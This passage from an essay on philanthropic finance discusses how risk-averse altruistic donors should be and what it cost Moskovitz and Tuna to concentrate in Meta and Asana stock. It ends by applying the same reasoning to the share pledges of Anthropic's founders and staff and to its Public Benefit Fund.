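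Brian Tomasik (2013) also thought that altruists should be much closer to risk-neutral than most investors, at least when they give to big charities that can keep growing. He guessed that $1 billion would do at most 300 to 500 times as much good as $1 million. If returns diminished at a constant rate over that range, his guess would imply an η of at least 0.10 to 0.17. That is well below the 0.375 Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell's charities, and a donor with an η that low would give up little to avoid risk.

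*Optimal Endowment Investing* (Muermann and Smetters, 2019) makes a separate argument for risk in large endowments. In its model, risk-taking reduces free-riding, the temptation for each donor to leave the giving to others. Good Ventures has only one couple behind it, but other people watch what it gives, as some of GiveWell's donors did in 2021 and 2022. The effect seems real but much too small to justify losing billions.

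All three arguments support owning shares in general, but not holding mostly one company's shares, which earns investors no extra return for the added risk. Christiano suggested that investors with a rare cause hold each asset roughly in proportion to its share of the world's wealth, and sell some of whatever has risen fastest. Under that rule, Facebook would have made up far less than 1 per cent of the couple's portfolio.

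### Knowing the company and controlling it

A founder may have good reasons to expect more from a company than other investors do. Moskovitz had lived with Zuckerberg and built the early product with him. But he left Facebook in 2008, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Wringing the Most Good Out of a Facebook Fortune*, so by 2021 he had been gone for 13 years. He also had no reason to keep the shares for control, since Zuckerberg voted them under their agreement.

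Both reasons fit Asana much better, because Moskovitz ran the company and held most of the votes. Yet he bought heavily on the market in the months before and during the collapse, paying up to five times the price at the end of 2022. One bad year is weak evidence about a founder's judgement, but it does show that a founder with inside knowledge still can't tell how far rising interest rates will push down the share prices of unprofitable software companies. Control explains only some of the purchases, because the shares he bought on the market carried one vote each, while his founder's shares already carried ten each.

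Dickens makes an exception for assets that other altruists cannot buy. A founder's stake in a private company can diversify the combined holdings of like-minded donors, even if it makes up most of the founder's own wealth. The exception applied to Facebook until May 2012, when the company went public and anyone could buy its shares.

### When one donor pays for most of a field

Christiano noted that his starting intuition would need to change for a donor who provided a significant part of a cause's funding. Moskovitz and Tuna were such donors. *How dependent is the effective altruism movement on Dustin*, a 2020 forum post, estimated that their money covered about 90 per cent of the budget of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, two-thirds of the Centre for Effective Altruism's and 48 per cent of Rethink Priorities'.

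Suppose one donor pays for an entire field and returns are logarithmic, so that every doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good. The donor can choose between a certain budget of 1.25 times the present one and an even chance of halving or doubling it. Both options provide the same amount of money on average, since (0.5 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1.25. The good they do, measured from today's budget, is very different:

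- Gamble: ½ ln 0.5 + ½ ln 2 = 0
- Certain increase: ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22

The gamble is worth the same as leaving the budget alone, because the risk cancels out the whole 25 per cent expected gain. With an η of 0.375, it is worth as much as a guaranteed budget of 1.16 times the present one. With an η of 2, which is within the usual range for households, it is worth as much as a guaranteed cut to 0.80 times the present budget.

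The answer also depends on the donor's share of the field's money and on what happens to other donors' money. Assuming logarithmic returns, the next table shows what guaranteed multiple of the donor's own budget would be as good as the gamble. The middle row uses Open Philanthropy's 57 per cent share of the three main AI safety funders' grants in 2023.

| Donor's share of the field's money | Other donors' money stays level | Other donors' money halves or doubles too |
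|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 57% | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A small donor can safely gamble if other donors' money stays level, but should avoid the gamble if their money rises and falls with the small donor's. Suppose the field's budget is equally likely to halve or double, and a dollar does twice as much good in the first case and half as much in the second. A dollar kept safe then does 1.25 times the usual good on average. A gambled dollar halves or doubles along with the budget, so it does only 1.00 times the usual good, because it grows when extra money is least useful.

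Christiano had found this flaw in the small donor's case. Most investors own similar assets, so they lose money at the same time, and a cause with a million donors can be as exposed as a cause with one. Dickens concluded from this in *Asset allocation and leverage for altruists with constraints* that altruists should choose investments that improve the total pool of money meant for their causes, whatever the effect on their own portfolios.

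### How steep the losses really were

In *Against much financial risk tolerance* (2023), Philip Trammell went further than Christiano. He argued that philanthropists have little reason to take more risk than ordinary investors, and that 2022 was "more than bad luck". Cryptocurrency, Meta, Asana and the wider stock market all fell in the year FTX failed. Fraud was specific to FTX, but investors' retreat from risky assets hurt all of them. GiveWell's lowered forecast fits this view, because some of its other donors were losing money too.

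Trammell added that an endowment in safe bonds would have kept its value and could have done more good after the crash. That is true of short-term Treasury bills, but the broad American bond market lost about 13 per cent in 2022, and a conventional mix of 60 per cent shares and 40 per cent bonds lost about 16 per cent.

An Open Philanthropy staff member, commenting in a personal capacity, disagreed with Trammell about how quickly returns diminish. Extra malaria money may do less and less good in each village, but a funder can move on to the next village, and then to another cause, so returns across all of them diminish more slowly. The commenter cited Open Philanthropy's estimate of roughly 0.38 for GiveWell's charities. Trammell objected that this estimate applies only if everything else stays constant. In a crash, other funders have less to give and the poor may have less themselves, so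 the value of a dollar rises by more than the estimate implies.

The commenter replied that most of what poor rural families live on does not follow the stock market from year to year. Subsistence farming alone provides about half the calories in rural Africa, and government spending and foreign aid are fairly steady. The link is probably stronger over several decades, but the couple plan to spend their money within their lifetimes. The commenter's argument seems right for global health, where Open Philanthropy is one funder among many. It is less convincing for AI safety, which in 2022 had two large funders, one dependent on technology shares and the other on a cryptocurrency exchange.

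Sudden changes in funding are harmful in themselves. Trammell compared a charity that loses a grant to a family that has to pay to move to a smaller flat because it can't shrink the one it has. Staff lose time finding other jobs, and Tomasik thought steady money mattered most to small organisations with few backers. In 2022 Open Philanthropy's unspent capital protected most grantees from sudden cuts, and its total giving rose. The harm was mainly to plans, such as GiveWell's expansion and the delayed work on lead. A donor already spending 8 or 10 per cent of the fortune each year would have had to cut much more.

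### What it would have cost to sell

The harm from concentration can be estimated without looking at how Meta turned out. Over a year, risk is as bad for a donor as losing a share of the portfolio roughly equal to η times half its variance. A portfolio with 60 per cent in Facebook and 40 per cent in an index fund has a volatility of about 27 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the index fund alone. If both have the same expected return, the extra risk is as bad as losing 2.3 per cent of the portfolio every year under logarithmic returns (η = 1), or 0.9 per cent with an η of 0.375. On $20 billion, that is between $180 million and $470 million a year. For comparison, Open Philanthropy recommended a little over $400 million in grants in 2021.

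Dickens's estimate in April 2022 was larger. He estimated that effective altruists had about $30 billion in concentrated investments and that diversifying could be worth $1 billion a year, or at least $500 million. He compared those investments with a global mix of shares, bonds and property, with enough borrowing to hold $1.60 of assets for each dollar invested. That mix did well from 1973 to 2013 but would have done very badly in 2022, because shares and bonds fell together. The 60/40 mix with the same borrowing would have lost about a quarter of its value that year, though Meta's owners lost far more.

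Tax was a weaker reason to delay selling than it appears. Dickens calculated that an ordinary investor needs 4.4 years to make up for a 15 per cent tax on selling, and 11.1 years at the 33.3 per cent that a rich Californian pays. Moskovitz could avoid nearly all of this tax by giving the shares to the foundation and letting it sell them.

The foundation route had a different drawback. A private foundation with $10 billion has to pay out about $500 million a year, and for most of the 2010s Open Philanthropy could not find that many grants it wanted to make. A donor-advised fund has no such rule, though Dickens notes that these funds charge fees and limit the choice of investments. So the couple had workable ways to diversify faster. These required giving up the money permanently, but that was a small sacrifice for people who had promised to give away virtually everything.

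Jonas Vollmer complained in *EA Forum discourse tracks actual stakes very poorly* that effective altruists argued over millions in spending and ignored the failure to hedge Meta and Asana stock, which he counted among failures that had cost $1 billion to $30 billion in 2022. One reply was that the shares belonged to private people, whose finances were their own business. Another was that hedging might be impractical. Hedging would certainly have been expensive. By the standard option-pricing formula, a year's insurance against losses beyond 20 per cent on a share as volatile as Facebook's costs 5 or 6 per cent of its value, compared with a one-off cost of less than 2 per cent for donating and selling the share.

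Keeping so much Meta stock after 2012 therefore looks like a mistake for the money the couple had already decided to give away, even though it made them richer. The mistake was smaller than a 64 per cent fall suggests, because they were selling and donating all along, the foundation had diversified, and the yearly cost of the risk for global health was probably closer to 1 per cent of assets than to 2 per cent. Adding to the Asana stake is harder to defend, because each purchase increased a risk they already had.

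### The pledges from Anthropic

Anthropic's founders and staff now face a similar choice with far more money. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026), a Fortune article published four days after Anthropic's shares began trading, describes the company's giving as only as big as its share price. The company has put 846.8 million shares in a Public Benefit Fund and matches employees' pledged shares at up to three to one. The fund, pledges and matches together were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share and $144 billion at the 23 November close of $87.64. The $12 billion fall is six times what Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026. A further fall of 77 per cent, like Meta's, would leave about $33 billion.

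The seven founders have also promised to give away 80 per cent of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the flotation price. The company's filing calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Moskovitz and Tuna's promise is not binding either, but by the time Meta's stock fell they had irrevocably given billions to their foundation.

Having thousands of donors instead of one couple will bring more opinions about what to fund, but it won't reduce the financial risk, because they all own Anthropic stock. Good Ventures' donors also own it, through their early investment. The new donors belong in the right-hand column of the table above. Lewars warns that if AI valuations crash, most of effective altruism's funding will crash at once, just when a dollar does the most good. Many of these donors cannot sell yet, and the founders may have to wait up to a year. But when Anthropic's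 staff had a chance to sell some shares in April 2026, they kept so many that the buyers could not get the amount they wanted.

The founders have a better reason to keep their shares than Moskovitz had with Meta, since they still run the company and may need their votes. Donors who care about AI risk also have a reason to hold AI shares that never applied to holding Meta stock to fund malaria work. If AI advances quickly, AI shares will probably rise and safety work may become more urgent, so the money would arrive when it was most useful. *When to diversify?*, a post published after FTX's collapse, used rough numbers to find that such a donor might reasonably hold 20 per cent of a portfolio in AI stocks, which is far less concentrated than holding nearly all of it in one company. For global health, the argument may even favour holding fewer AI shares, since a richer world would need less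 aid.

The Public Benefit Fund makes charitable funding depend even more on Anthropic's success. Anthropic's board may add another 2 per cent of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by half, reportedly starting from the flotation price. If the shares rose 50 per cent to $124.50 and the board did so, the fund would more than double, from about $70 billion to about $148 billion. The fund has announced no timetable for paying any of this out, so charities that hire now in the hope of a grant are relying on a future share price.
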